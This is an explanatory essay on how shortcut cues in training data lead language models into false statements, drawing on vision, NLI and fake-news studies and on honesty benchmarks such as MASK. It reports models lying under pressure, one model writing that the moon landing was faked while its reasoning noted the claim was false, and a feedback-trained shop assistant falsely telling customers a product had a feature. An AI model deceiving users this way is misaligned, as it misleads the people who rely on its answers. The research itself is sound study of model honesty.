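# Shortcut cues in pretraining data as a cause of false and dishonest statements by language models

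## Shortcut learning in text inference and image recognition

Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. They sometimes state falsehoods, partly because some facts were rare or absent in the text they learned from. A model can also give a false answer by following a superficial cue, such as a surname or a familiar phrasing, that usually went with one answer in its training text but goes with a different one in the current case. Researchers in image recognition and text inference encountered this second problem years before chatbots were common. They called it shortcut learning and developed ways to test for it.

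A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. At each step the model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could follow. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce a quantity called the loss:

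loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding text)

The pretraining loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next in the text. It does not measure whether the resulting sentence is true or what the prediction was based on. Any input feature that helps predict the next token can lower the loss, so training tends to make the model use it.

Suppose 90 of every 100 people called Rossi in the training text were born in Italy. A model that has learned nothing else about a particular Rossi minimizes its average loss by assigning a 90% probability to Italy. The surname is a cue, meaning a feature of the input that predicts the answer in the training data, whether or not it bears on the answer. The link is a spurious correlation, because being called Rossi does not make someone Italian-born. Inferring Italy from the surname is a shortcut, a rule based on a cue that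 works on data like the training data and fails when the cue predicts the wrong answer. For the other ten Rossis, the model favours a false answer even though its training worked as designed.

### What counts as a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. In their account, only some of the rules a network could adopt fit the training examples, and only some of those also fit new examples from the same source, which is what an ordinary test set contains. The rule the designers intended and the shortcuts get the same high score on such a test, so telling them apart requires examples that differ systematically from the training data.

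One demonstration of shortcut learning used pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could have told them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. A standard small network used position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters broke the link between position and shape.

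The best-known case from real photographs is a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image tagger pictures of cows in several settings. It labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence, but for one seaside picture its top five labels included "water" and "beach" and no animal. They then measured the effect of unfamiliar backgrounds using pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. Each camera is fixed in place, so its background hardly changes between pictures. A network trained on ten locations in the American Southwest misclassified 19% of the animal pictures from those locations and 41% of those from nine new ones.

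It is less clear how much of that gap comes from the background. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. A crop still contains some background, and a new location also brings a different camera and different light. The figures therefore measure the combined effect of these changes, including the change in background.

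Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts to the way classifiers learn. Training only requires a network to separate the categories in the dataset, so any feature that does this will suffice, and the usual loss function encourages the network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. If grass is enough to identify the cow in most photographs, learning the cow's shape adds little accuracy. A bigger dataset does not fix this by itself, because cows often stand on grass, and ten million photographs will show much the same imbalance as ten thousand.

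### Natural language inference

Text datasets also contained shortcut cues, including those for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or leaves open another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors" and contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch." It leaves open whether some puppies are running to catch a stick, so that hypothesis is labeled "neutral". In the 2010s many researchers treated NLI as a test of language understanding, since a system would seem to need the meaning of both sentences to do it.

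The largest datasets came from crowd workers. For the Stanford dataset, SNLI, each worker read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each kind, which produced about 550,000 labelled pairs. A successor, MultiNLI, applied the method to fiction, letters, telephone speech and other genres.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, a classifier should do no better than the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common label. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, against a baseline of 34.3%, and 53.9% on MultiNLI, against a baseline of 35.4%.

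Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test at the same time, using a neural network on ten datasets. Their model reached 69.0% on SNLI and beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. One of the six covers the roles that people and things play in events, and there the model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. On the other four datasets it learned nothing useful and predicted the majority label, so the flaw was in particular datasets rather than in the task itself.

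The telltale words came from the ways crowd workers saved effort. They could quickly contradict a caption about somebody doing something by writing that the person was asleep or that nobody was there. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred in a contradiction 88% of the time. "Cat" was also associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. For entailments, the workers used vaguer words, such as "animal" for dog or "outdoors" for beach. For neutral hypotheses, they added a detail or a motive, using words like "tall" and "because" and making the sentences longer. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these habits to the instructions. The two-dogs example above comes from the guidelines the SNLI workers read, and it already contains "animals", "outdoors"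 and a purpose clause.

A model that sees both sentences might ignore the cues in the data. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into those their premise-blind classifier got right ("Easy") and those it got wrong ("Hard"), then ran three leading NLI models on each group. On SNLI, the best of the three scored 93.4% on Easy pairs and 72.7% on Hard ones. Guessing would get about a third right, so the model was plainly doing more than spotting words, but a good part of its overall score of 86.5% came from pairs that a model could solve without the premise. The Hard pairs may also be more difficult for other reasons, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that the models used the cues.

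McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) gave stronger evidence of shortcut learning in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that NLI models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". Two narrower rules fail in similar ways. One accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". The other accepts any complete clause from the premise, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept".

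The training data contained few examples that would discourage this. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that fitted the word-overlap rule and 261 that went against it. Even those 261 were weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut based on the word "not".

The HANS test set has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The suspected rules give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models that had done well on MultiNLI's own test were tested on HANS, including BERT, a pretrained language model from Google that was then the state of the art. They got almost everything right where the rules worked, but mostly scored below 10% where the rules failed. A model that was merely confused by the sentences would have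 scored near 50%, the score for random guessing, so scores this low mean that the models were consistently applying the wrong rule.

BERT scored 0% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Yet other experiments had shown that it could handle subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. So BERT most likely had the information but did not use it for this task. In much the same way, a language model may make a false statement by following a cue even though the relevant knowledge is in its parameters.

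Crowd workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%), so the overlap rule does not explain their errors.

The NLI models of 2018 and 2019 were small, and each had learned the task from one or two narrow datasets, so their scores are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do on the same sentences.

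### Which of two predictive features a model learns

A network can sometimes predict the label from either the animal or the grass. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that influence which feature the network uses, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label. With labels +1 and −1, it is the probability that the sign of the feature's value matches the label. Availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. A background that fills most of the picture is more available than a small bird in the middle of it.

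The researchers built artificial datasets in which every example had two hidden features. They could set how well each feature predicted the label independently of how much of the input signal it took up. The "core" feature matched the label 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature matched it 90% of the time or less, but took up more of the signal. For each trained network, they measured how much more its decisions relied on the shortcut feature than those of a statistically optimal classifier given the same data.

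When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. If its advantage in availability was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs, showed almost none.

A theorem for an idealised two-layer network, derived with some approximations, also shows when a bias towards more available features arises. A linear network has no such bias. A network with the common ReLU nonlinearity is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the feature's availability and *μ* is a number that rises with its predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network is therefore more sensitive to the more available one. A cue that is right 85% of the time needs to be only about a quarter more available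 to overtake a feature that is right 90% of the time.

Hermann and colleagues found the same thing in photographs of land birds and water birds. They held the bird's predictivity at 99% and gradually made the background more predictive. Accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell on pictures where they conflicted. Both changes were far steeper than for an optimal classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour raised accuracy on the conflicting pictures.

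In an informal experiment in 2026, a researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with public weights, to sort passages into two categories. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower task.) Every passage in the first category was code in Spanish, and every passage in the second was prose in English, so the language and the type of text each predicted the category perfectly. When the model was then given Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

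The researcher repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features. A single number for each feature, its "strength", accounted for most of the outcomes, much as a chess rating does for players. Strengths calculated from all the other pairs predicted the winner of a held-out pair 92% of the time. Language and leetspeak, in which digits replace letters, ranked near the top. Truthfulness, meaning whether a passage was accurate or asserted falsehoods, ranked near the bottom. In one contest between truthfulness and emotional tone, the model classified a passage as "not emotional" because of its flat style, although every sentence in it was false. A much larger model from the same family gave truthfulness only a little more weight, unless the prompt specified it as the property to look for.

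The researcher was about 80% confident that the overall account was right, and worried mainly about the quality of the passages, which another model had written. The experiment also tested fine-tuned classifiers, and pretraining might rank features differently. But if the ranking is similar, a model is more likely to learn style than truth whenever the two go together in the training text.

### The diagnostic tools

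What outlasted the models of that period was a set of tests, and they support conclusions of different strength.

The hypothesis-only experiments are cue-only tests, which give a model the suspected cue and nothing else. Success above chance shows that the cue predicts the answer in this dataset, but not that a model with the full input relies on it. Failure doesn't show that the dataset is free of shortcuts either. The overlap rule that HANS exposed depends on comparing the two sentences, so a test that hides the premise could not have found it.

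Measuring accuracy by subgroup means sorting the test cases by whether the cue points to the right answer, then comparing the unmodified model's scores on the two groups. The comparisons of Easy and Hard pairs and of birds on matching and conflicting backgrounds both used this method. It takes little effort and needs no new data, but the two groups may differ in something besides the cue.

A counterfactual test changes the cue and keeps the right answer fixed, or the reverse, to see which one the model follows. Geirhos and colleagues describe a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard image networks of the time labelled an elephant. The test must change only one thing at a time. For the HANS test set, McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that kept every sentence plausible even with its nouns swapped, and used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in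 the training data in each relevant construction. Otherwise, a wrong answer might reflect an odd sentence or an unfamiliar verb. Even a perfect counterfactual test doesn't show where the model learned to rely on the cue.

To test whether a cue in the training data causes a behaviour, researchers add an artificial correlation to the data, such as a pixel whose value reveals the category. They then train a model and record how far its accuracy drops on clean data. Because they added the cue themselves, they know that the data caused the behaviour. The experiment shows that a model of this kind can learn a cue of this kind, but not whether some natural cue had the same effect in a model already in use.

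### A cue-only test on fake news

The cue-only test is still useful, and a recent example concerns telling true news from false. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines one of the most widely used datasets for training fake-news detectors. The dataset contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Detectors trained on it routinely score above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1.

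Verma first tested a classifier on only the "subject" field attached to each article. It scored a perfect 1.000, because no subject label occurs among both the real and the fake articles. The text also contains the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, and thousands of duplicates inflate the scores further. A simple classifier using only the text scored 0.994. After Verma removed the agency's name and the duplicates, it still scored 0.981, and after he also deleted the thousand most predictive words, it scored 0.926. By then the cue was house style in general. "Said" and the names of weekdays marked a Reuters article, while "video" and "featured image" marked the others.

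The decisive test used a different collection, 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation of true from false. All of them were less accurate than a rule that always answers "real". Part of the drop may come from the change in length, since the detectors were trained on whole articles and tested on single sentences, but a detector that could recognise falsehood should still have scored higher.

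Verma also fine-tuned a more capable model, DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT. It beat the simple classifier on the ordinary test, with an F1 of 0.999. But when the topics in the test differed from those in training, DistilBERT lost 12.9 points on a measure of ranking quality, while the simple classifier lost 5.2. DistilBERT's score on validation data, the held-out examples that developers use to choose between versions of a model, stayed near 1 throughout and so did not reveal this weakness.

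Verma attributes the failure to the collection having no publisher with both true and false articles. A rule about publishers therefore fits the data as well as a rule about truth, and the model learns the easier one. The same ambiguity arises in any body of text where true and false statements differ in style.

### What does not carry over to language models

NLI models chose among three labels, so the accuracy of a cue could be compared with a majority baseline of 34.3%. There is no such baseline for a language model's open-ended answers. Before running a cue-only test, an investigator has to decide which continuations count as the same answer and work out how often a model would give that answer without the cue. Later searches for cues in language models have had to build these comparisons from scratch.

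Cues are harder to find in pretraining data because there is so much more of it. MultiNLI's training set has 392,702 pairs, few enough for McCoy and colleagues to count those that supported their rule and those that contradicted it. Pretraining collections run to trillions of words, and the companies behind most leading models do not publish theirs. No one can read through such a collection looking for cues like "Nobody" and "sleeping", so researchers usually have to start from the model's errors and work backwards. Removing cues by hand had mixed success even on the small datasets, and it is harder at this scale.

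*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, separates correlations that come from the world from those that come from how the data was collected. Water behind a water bird is of the first kind. The Reuters tag is of the second kind, as is a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on pictures of water birds. A model loses nothing of value without cues of the second kind, but many cues in pretraining text are of the first kind, and it is less clear that using them is a fault. Poliak and colleagues met this problem in the dataset where their premise-blind network did best. The network correctly classified experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient, and they doubted that exploiting such a regularity of the real world was strictly wrong.

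The survey defines a correlation as spurious only relative to a task, and a language model has no single task. It should use the surname to guess where a stranger called Rossi probably comes from, but when asked where a particular Rossi was born, it should use what it knows about that person and otherwise admit that it does not know. The distinction that Geirhos and colleagues draw is also less clear here. Their shortcuts pass every test on familiar data and fail on unfamiliar data, whereas the surname rule already fails for one Rossi in ten within the training text. An average score of 90% would look good but hide that the errors all fall on the same people.

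## When a false statement is dishonest, and what else causes one

A model that gives Italy as the birthplace of a person named Rossi who was born in Argentina has made a false statement, but not necessarily a dishonest one. Truthfulness means saying what is true, while honesty means saying what one believes. A witness who misremembers a date is honest but wrong, while one who tries to mislead the court is dishonest even if the date they give happens to be right.

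Developers of language models have often confused honesty with accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, point out that many supposed tests of honesty only check whether a model's answers are correct. A model's score on such a test rises as it learns more facts, even if it is just as likely as before to contradict what it knows.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

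Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to deceive, as long as it answers related questions consistently. This definition of belief depends only on behaviour, so it leaves open whether a model believes things the way a person does.

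MASK has 1,500 test cases, each about a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance by asking for a press statement on behalf of a client who would be embarrassed by the truth. The testers also ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. A second language model records which version of the proposition each reply supports. If the reply under pressure contradicts a consistent neutral answer, it counts as a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the neutral answer with the facts. In a sample of 150 cases, hand labels matched the automated verdicts 86.4% of the time.

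Most of the models lied in more than a third of cases. Among the best-known models, the rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

MASK's designers built intent into the scenarios rather than checking it in each case, assuming that a false press statement would mislead its readers. Scale Labs, which helped to create the benchmark, runs a *MASK* leaderboard on a private set of 500 cases. About a fifth ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and an eighth ask for disinformation, so part of the score reflects obedience to a user who wants something false. When a model's neutral answers conflict, the scoring assigns it no belief and never counts the case as a lie. As Scale Labs acknowledges, this raises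 the honesty score (one minus the share of lies) when a model's beliefs are unclear.

Scores on the leaderboard run from about 42 to 96 out of 100. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 45% for its own model and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Honesty under pressure does not improve with every release. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 ranked that model behind two earlier ones, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8.

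Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a further decline. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant. Mythos 5.1 would write that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt steered it to do so. In the reasoning it wrote beforehand, it recognised that the claim was false but judged the request "low-harm".

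MASK covers only outright falsehoods. A later benchmark, Liar's Bench, also includes deception by omission and by true but irrelevant statements, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026).

### A measure that leaves beliefs out

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, measure what they call epistemic honesty, which means claiming no more than one has grounds for. They do not try to establish what a model believes. Instead, they ask 3,000 questions that it probably cannot answer, in four equal groups: invented people and things, events after the model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and documents with the relevant detail blacked out. A program then sorts the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, and flat answers that are right or wrong. The score is a weighted sum:

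score = 0.30 × restraint + 0.45 × avoidance of flat falsehoods + 0.25 × calibration

Restraint is the share of replies that abstain or hedge. Avoidance is the share of replies that are not flat false answers. Calibration is how closely the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it answers flatly.

Fourteen models scored between 0.31 (GPT-4o mini) and 0.81 (Claude 5 Sonnet), although a check against human coders suggested that the program exaggerated the differences. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scored 0.78, well above the much newer GPT-5.4-mini at 0.41. The weights favour caution because, calibration aside, an abstention earns 0.75 and a correct flat answer only 0.45. A model that knows an obscure fact therefore scores higher by abstaining than by stating it plainly.

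This measure and MASK can score the same reply differently. A model that makes up a stranger's birthday has not lied by MASK's standard, because it had no belief to contradict, but Şenol and colleagues would mark it down for flatly stating a falsehood. Neither test targets known-fact errors, in which a model gives a false answer even though it answers the relevant factual questions correctly when asked them separately. MASK's prompts give the model a motive to say something false, and Şenol and colleagues choose questions the model probably can't answer.

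### What produces a false statement

The simplest cause is missing knowledge, where the model cannot produce or recognise the fact under any reasonable prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three chatbots, when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

An imitated falsehood is one that the model repeats because the training text contains it. For example, many people have written that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and a model may learn this from them. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, tests for such misconceptions. Ren and colleagues recount that larger models at first did worse on it because they repeated more misconceptions, but that still larger models later reversed the trend.

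A shortcut such as the surname rule can produce a falsehood that appears nowhere in the training text, even if the text gives every Rossi's birthplace correctly.

Rewarded guessing happens when a model has learned in training that guessing is rewarded more than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, and none was in the right season.

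To lie deliberately, a model must have the truth available and assert something else for some purpose. Mythos 5.1 came close to this when it wrote about a faked moon landing to satisfy its instructions.

One false statement can have several causes. DeepSeek-V3 apparently lacked the birthday it was asked for, and it gave a date anyway because it had a habit of guessing. The cause is seldom clear from the wrong answer alone, so it helps to ask again in different ways. A model that lacks the fact will often change its answer between attempts, while an imitated falsehood tends to stay the same. A shortcut error should disappear when the cue is removed, and a lie should disappear when the model no longer has a motive for it.

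### Errors from error-free data

The main alternative to the shortcut account explains false statements without misleading cues. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that models continue to make them because of how developers grade the models.

Their proof links producing valid statements to recognising them. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. Now set a quiz in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz: an item counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as "invalid" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

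rate of false output ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Both kinds of quiz mistake imply false output. If an error passes as valid, the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so it produces that error at least that often. If a valid statement fails, the model has given it too little probability. But a well-trained model still gives the low-probability statements about the right total probability, and the valid ones among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest falls on errors. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of item makes up only half the quiz.

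The last term, δ, is the amount by which that total is off. It is a mild form of miscalibration, a mismatch between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the |V|/|E| term is only about half a percentage point.

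The quiz is hard when facts follow no pattern. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred from their name, so a model that has never seen the date cannot pick it out from the other 364. To estimate how many such facts a model has missed, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. For example, a naturalist who has seen many species only once should expect to find new ones.

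So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once indicates how much the model never saw, so the facts it gets wrong need not be the ones it saw once. The full bound is lower by (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

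None of this makes false statements inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" can avoid them entirely, though it would model the training text poorly. Developers could therefore try to remove the errors in post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of how benchmarks are graded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine give no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer also loses no points, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

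Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then scores an average of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points for answering, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The reasoning about incentives is sound, but they offer no experiment showing that models guess less when developers grade them this way.

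### Where guessing and shortcuts meet

The result about facts seen once assumes that the right answers are random and independent, so there is no pattern to exploit. Birthdays nearly fit this assumption, but birthplaces don't, because a surname or the name of a school carries some information about them. The two accounts complement each other for facts like birthplaces, since Kalai and colleagues explain why the model guesses and the cue explains which guess it makes.

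Kalai and colleagues also discuss models that fit the data badly, and their example is much like a shortcut. A trigram model predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. If the two openings are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time about whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next. They also mention unfamiliar questions, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The usual association between lead and weight could act as a cue in that question.

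The shortcut account adds most when it explains known-fact errors. Kalai and colleagues note that large models are rarely wrong about facts that appear often in the training text, such as Einstein's birthday. If a model states such a fact correctly in one context and incorrectly in another, a cue might explain the error, but missing knowledge cannot. The inequality still holds, since it sets a minimum for errors of every kind, but it does not explain this error. How much the shortcut account matters in practice therefore depends on how common known-fact errors are, which researchers have to measure.

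The accounts also differ on the remedy. Giving credit for "I don't know" helps when the model is unsure, but a cue can make it confident. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to Italy as the birthplace of anyone with the surname Rossi. The test sets a confidence target of 75%, so a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and "I don't know" earns zero. Answering "Italy" earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, so the model should answer. If 90% of Rossis were born in Italy, the model is perfectly calibrated across all of them but still gives the wrong birthplace for the other 10%.

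### Whether a shortcut error is dishonest

Suppose a model reliably answers "Argentina" when someone asks where a chemist named Rossi was born, but calls her "the Italian-born chemist" when it writes her biography.

This is not a lie on the ordinary definition, because a liar says something they believe to be false and wants the listener to accept it. Here the surname prompted "Italian-born", the knowledge about Argentina did not affect the answer, and the error served no purpose. People make similar slips without lying. If you ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people will answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

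This argument is conclusive when the model never knew the birthplace, but it is weaker for the chemist. By Ren and colleagues' own test, the model believes she was born in Argentina, because it consistently gives that answer when it is not under pressure. Whether its error is a lie therefore depends only on intent, which they assume in MASK instead of measuring. An ordinary request for a biography gives the model no obvious motive to deceive, which suggests an innocent error, but a transcript alone cannot prove that.

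Anthropic applies a stricter standard in its June system card. One of its tests asks about a false premise both directly ("Does X exist?") and in a way that takes it for granted ("How is X usually applied?"). Anthropic calls it dishonest for a model to reject the premise in the first case but go along with it in the second, because the model "is accepting something it knows to be false". This standard is attractive because it needs no theory of machine intentions. It also fits the user's position, since the biography misleads its readers whatever happened inside the model.

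But by the same standard, everyone who answers "two" to the question about Moses would be dishonest. A contradiction shows that the model could produce the right answer in another context, but not that it considered that answer when it made the error. The moon-landing case is stronger evidence of dishonesty because Mythos 5.1 had already identified the claim as false in its written reasoning. Questioning the model afterwards is less informative. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o about its earlier replies, its admissions and denials matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases, but a model that had made an honest mistake might also retract its answer when asked about it.

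A third view is that the model asserts things without regard to whether they are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit and distinguished it from lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that bullshit doesn't require a bullshitter, because any process rewarded for sounding convincing, whether or not it is accurate, works in the same way. Pretraining may be such a process, since its loss does not depend on truth. Hicks et al. (2024) distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also conceals the speaker's aims. A shortcut error would be soft bullshit at most.

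Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn indifference into a number. Over many statements, they compare the probability *p* that a model assigns to a statement being true with its explicit claim *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false":

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between *p* and *y*|

The index is near 0 if the model's claims consistently match its beliefs or consistently contradict them, because a consistent liar's claims still depend on what it believes. It is near 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated.

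Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. They used a version of Llama-3-8b as the assistant in a simulated shop and told it that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted. Before this training, the assistant claimed in 11.8% of cases that the product had the feature. Afterwards, it did so in 67.9%. When it had no information about the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but not much more confused about it.

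That is good evidence of indifference in a model that has learned to please customers, but not in one that follows the surname shortcut. A surname is evidence about a birthplace, and a model that follows a cue that is right nine times in ten is hardly indifferent to the facts. DeVilling's broader criterion covers too much. If a reward that ignores truth were enough, everything a base model writes would be bullshit, including its correct answers, and calling the false ones bullshit would not identify what is wrong with them. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) mentions an alternative from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who judges a statement by its content instead of the speaker's attitude. That criterion does not fit "Rossi was born in Italy" either, because the only thing wrong with the statement's content is that it is false.

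The third view still comes closest to describing the chemist's biography, without the word "bullshit" and the suggestion of not caring. The model made a claim without using the relevant information it had learned, which is carelessness more than a lack of candour. "Dishonest" is the right word when separate evidence shows that the model had identified the claim as false at the time, as in the moon-landing case. If the model never learned Rossi's birthplace, the fault in stating one is overconfidence.

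## Testing whether the model had the knowledge

When a model gives the wrong birthplace for a chemist named Rossi, an investigator first needs to find out whether it had learned the right one. If it hadn't, the basic problem is missing knowledge. If it had, something else kept the model from giving the right answer, possibly a shortcut.

Researchers test whether a model knew a fact, such as a person's birthplace, by trying to get the true answer from the same model in some other way, because they can't look it up in the parameters as they would in a database. Their procedures differ in how much help the model gets and how consistently it has to succeed, and these choices strongly affect how many errors researchers attribute to knowledge the model had but didn't use.

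Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the test in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, putting 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors, but in a separate conversation it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. When asked separately about their own false supporting claims, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues called the pattern snowballing because the models usually began with "yes" or "no" and then made up evidence to match. However, the right answer to the follow-up question was usually "no", so a model that tended to say "no" would also have done well.

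### Encoded facts and known facts

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) distinguishes between storing a fact and being able to use it. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which pretraining datasets very probably include. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

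The researchers say a model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one where it probably learned it. To test this, they give the model the opening of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name. In one task the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the bassist's name. They say a model knows the fact if it can answer four questions without the article. Two go from the band to the bassist and two from the bassist to the band, with a formal and a conversational wording for each direction.

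The model answers each question *q* eight times, and another model grades the answers. The score for a question is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and the two definitions are

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks with the article

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without the article

The score leaves out refusals and partly right answers, so a model that fails a question has given wrong answers at least as often as right ones. If the model has encoded a fact but does not know it, this is a recall failure: it can reproduce the fact in one context but not in another.

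Many models can also generate intermediate text, which developers call thinking, before they answer. Calderon and colleagues always tested encoding without thinking, since a model might use it to work out an answer it had never stored. They tested knowledge both with and without thinking.

Among the 13 models tested, Google's Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 98% of the facts, OpenAI's GPT-5 had encoded 95%, and GPT-5.2 had encoded 92%. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall about 26% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall about 34%. With thinking, both models recalled more than half of these facts, and the range across all the models trained to think was 40% to 65%. Even with thinking, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 failed to recall 11–12% of all the facts despite having encoded them.

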